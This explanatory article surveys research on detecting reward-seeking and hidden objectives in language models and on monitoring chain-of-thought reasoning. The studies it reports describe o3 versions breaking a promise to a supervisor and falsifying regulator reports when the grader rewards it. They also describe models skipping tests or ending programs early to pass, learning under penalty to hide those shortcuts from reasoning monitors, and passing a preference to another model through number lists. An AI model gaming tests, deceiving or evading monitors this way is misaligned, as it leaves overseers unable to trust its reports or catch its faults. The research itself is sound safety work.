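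An experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI comes closer to detecting an objective that nobody planted. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and the model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by their answers. This is similar to a satellite fault that leaves no residual.

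The team separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership or its users want the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then measured

grader gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it) − (rate when the grader wants the opposite)

A model that follows its grader has a large positive gap. The documents have to describe both the grader's preference and the users', because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

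The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from different stages of one training run. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

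| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. The team also tested harmless coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

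To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. But on three other tests, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly, which the team attributes to weak training of that model. Two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests showed larger grader gaps than the original models. For one of them, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

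These results are good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader without anyone intending it. They come from a single training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. They also don't describe OpenAI's released version of o3, which had safety training. Højmark and colleagues say that if the method found no gap in another model, it would be unclear whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

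The experiment also doesn't show that the models were hiding anything. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late versions openly reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of cases. The gap doesn't indicate why a model follows its grader, either. The model could value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another goal, and both would produce the same measurement.

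### Evidence from the system under suspicion

Auditors did better when they looked beyond a model's ordinary answers, to its training data, its internal features or text it wrote outside the assistant's role. Navigation engineers also check satellite signals against other evidence, such as an aircraft's inertial sensors, which a spoofer's transmitter cannot affect. A model's internal features are less independent, because they come from the same network as the suspect answers and training can change both. On AuditBench models with the stronger concealment training, giving the auditing agent a tool that used the model's internal values lowered its success rate by almost 4 percentage points on average.

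Training data is more independent, because developers can keep a copy that the model can't alter. It was decisive in the auditing game partly because it contained documents describing the objective. The o3 versions, however, became more responsive to their grader through reinforcement learning, so an auditor searching their training data might find only programming tasks and scores.

The larger difference is that navigation engineers can estimate how often a monitor misses a fault. AuditBench gives miss rates for planted behaviours, but the average ranges from 49 to 78 per cent depending on the training, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training best represents future models. Objectives that nobody planted have no agreed miss rate, because researchers have no list of real cases to check the audits against.

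Suppose that one model in 100 had a hidden objective and that audits never raised a false alarm. If an audit found nothing, the chance of a hidden objective would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent with the lower miss rate, or to about 0.8 per cent with the higher one. The one-in-100 figure is also invented, because nobody has measured how often ordinary training produces a hidden objective.

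## Two training results in which the text stopped showing the problem

Audits and monitors rely heavily on what a model writes, and training can make that text less informative without correcting the model's behaviour. In one training run at Google, a model wrote less about taking shortcuts while its solutions showed more signs of them. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model with a particular preference wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists acquired the preference.

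### Why developers read a model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can check this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards because the model uses it to reach the answer. Everything the model has written becomes input for what it writes next, so if it writes that a task looks hard and that it will skip some tests, it becomes more likely to skip them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* makes a similar point about freely written reasoning. However, the reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates.

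In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much it helps a monitor to see a model's reasoning. They used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced OpenAI model while it trained on programming tasks. The model was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests, but it found two shortcuts that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers knew how many the monitor had missed.

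GPT-4o caught 60 per cent of these shortcuts when it read only the model's actions and outputs, and 95 per cent when it also read the reasoning. The improvement was larger for the first shortcut, from 40 to 93 per cent. These figures cover two blatant shortcuts that the researchers already knew about, so they don't show how many subtler ones the monitor would miss.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

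Because reasoning so often reveals shortcuts, developers might want to penalise the model whenever it does. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. After moderate training, the model was more capable and took no more shortcuts than before. After further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still taking shortcuts at a significant rate.

Google later produced a similar effect when a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The training run was small and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the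 model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the text would have concluded that the problem had more than halved. The table shows how many shortcuts the model would have mentioned if it had taken 100 at the start and that number had risen by 26 per cent, as the features that indicate shortcuts did.

| | Shortcuts | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
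|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| End of training | 126 | 80 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence is limited to these two runs, but it agrees with what Baker and colleagues found in a deliberate experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

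### How training weakens a check

This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose honest work passes the tests half the time and a shortcut always passes. A pass adds 1 point, and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning subtracts 1 point.

| Behaviour | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0 |
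| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The penalty makes honest work score higher than a shortcut the model mentions, but a shortcut it doesn't mention still scores twice as much as honest work. This could also explain why moderate training helped in Baker and colleagues' experiment. If the model rarely took unmentioned shortcuts at first, the penalty would initially favour honest work, and unmentioned shortcuts would replace it only once the model had found them and training had reinforced them.

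A satellite does not adapt to the receiver's test in this way. Its clock fails for physical reasons, in the same way whether or not a receiver checks it. Engineers can therefore measure how often a test misses a clock fault and keep using that figure after installing the test in thousands of aircraft. In Google's training run, the share of shortcuts that a reader of the reasoning would have missed rose more than threefold, so a miss rate measured at the start would have been far too low by the end.

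A spoofer can adapt to a detector too, but only by studying it, whereas training against a check adapts the model automatically.

A check can keep more of its value if developers use it only to observe the model and leave it out of the score. But Baker and colleagues point out that even then, if developers fix only the flaws that a monitor reveals, training might gradually favour shortcuts that the monitor can't detect. They had found no evidence of this.

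### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment under a wider range of conditions in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about the animal. Finally, they asked the student each of 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times.

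Some students picked up the teacher's preference. One trained only on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats answered, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, mainly when the teacher and student had the same starting model. In the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it only for cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen for several more animals, including eagle, owl and wolf, but not for dolphin. They also found it in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1.

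The filter removed any explicit mention of animals, so the preference must have passed through the choice of numbers. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to the places in the lists where the teacher and student would have predicted different fragments. When they excluded those places from training, the effect disappeared. A format check would not have found these places, because any three-digit number was acceptable there.

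The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small correction to it. For a table of network values W₀, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two much smaller tables that training adjusts, α scales the correction, and r, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full training adjusts 16 million values, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

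Before training, Qwen named a wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 1.0 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. For the animals tested, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the network's weights. They suggest that at certain ranks the student can reproduce the teacher's pattern of digits only through a change that also affects its preferences.

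The student's opening instruction also affected the results. The default instruction identifies the model as Qwen and describes it as a helpful assistant. Nief and colleagues trained and tested students with this instruction, with a similar one that named ChatGPT, or with none. The table shows the share of answers that named a wolf, at a rank of 32.

| Instruction during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no instruction | Tested as ChatGPT |
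|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

In each column, the student trained and tested with the same instruction has the highest figure. In further tests of cat and eagle preferences with the default instruction, the effect depended largely on the word "Qwen". The effect mostly remained when the researchers applied the LoRA correction only while the network processed that word, but largely disappeared when they applied it everywhere else.

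Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unreliable way to pass on behaviour. Their evidence is good for the small open-weight models they tested, but less informative about OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. The preferences were also harmless, so the results don't show how easily a more complex objective would pass between models.

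### What single outputs can miss

In Google's run, the shortcut was still present in the solution, so a careful code review could have found it even when the reasoning didn't mention it. In the subliminal learning experiments, a reviewer could have checked every list of numbers and found nothing wrong, because the preference was present only in the pattern across the lists.

Suppose the teacher's preference made it write the digit 7 in 10.5 per cent of places instead of 10 per cent. A list of ten three-digit numbers contains 30 digits, so the expected number of 7s would rise from 3 to 3.15, too small a change to detect in one list. In 10,000 such lists, it would rise from 30,000 to 31,500. If the digits were independent, that increase would be about nine standard deviations and easy to detect. The running total used to detect a slow spoofer accumulates weak evidence in the same way.

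The real pattern may be much more complicated than an excess of one digit, and finding it wouldn't reveal that the teacher loved wolves.

Testing the student's behaviour is more direct, but the tester has to ask the right question under the right conditions. The student trained with the Qwen instruction named a wolf in half of its answers with that instruction and in only 12.9 per cent without any. An auditor who left out the instruction could easily have missed the preference. Audits of planted objectives are similarly difficult when a model shows a behaviour only in particular situations.

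### Reasoning that developers keep out of training

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence despite these two results. In Google's run and in Baker and colleagues' experiment, it became less informative after it affected the model's score, and developers can try to keep the two separate. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a researcher describes rewarding a model only for its actions during reinforcement learning, to avoid teaching it to trick whatever grades its reasoning. The separation was incomplete because an earlier training stage had put some pressure on the reasoning.

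*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 OpenAI conference paper, supports this approach. It found that most leading models are "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", and that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced this. Monitoring a model's reasoning worked better than monitoring its actions alone. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would cost more to run.

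One reason for these results may be that models have limited control over what appears in their reasoning, which makes it hard for them to keep a plan out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that this control was low across leading models. However, Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this kind of control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist.

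Later evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that could make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first, solving problems without written reasoning, improved in models that predict text better and with some changes in network design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second, which is control over what the reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding about reinforcement learning, which came from measuring how well monitors worked on existing models.

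The UK AI Security Institute has seen signs of such a decline in its tests of leading models before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Researchers are also testing whether training can restore what it has damaged. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this with mutual information:

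information = H(output) − H(output given the reasoning)

H is the uncertainty, in bits. If two outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the reasoning always makes one of them 90 per cent likely, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the reasoning supplies 0.53 bits.

This reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one. The team tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, including training against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning. But reasoning can predict an output without giving the motive for it. A purchasing assistant that always wrote "I will recommend this supplier" before doing so would score well on this measure, even if it never revealed why it favoured that supplier.
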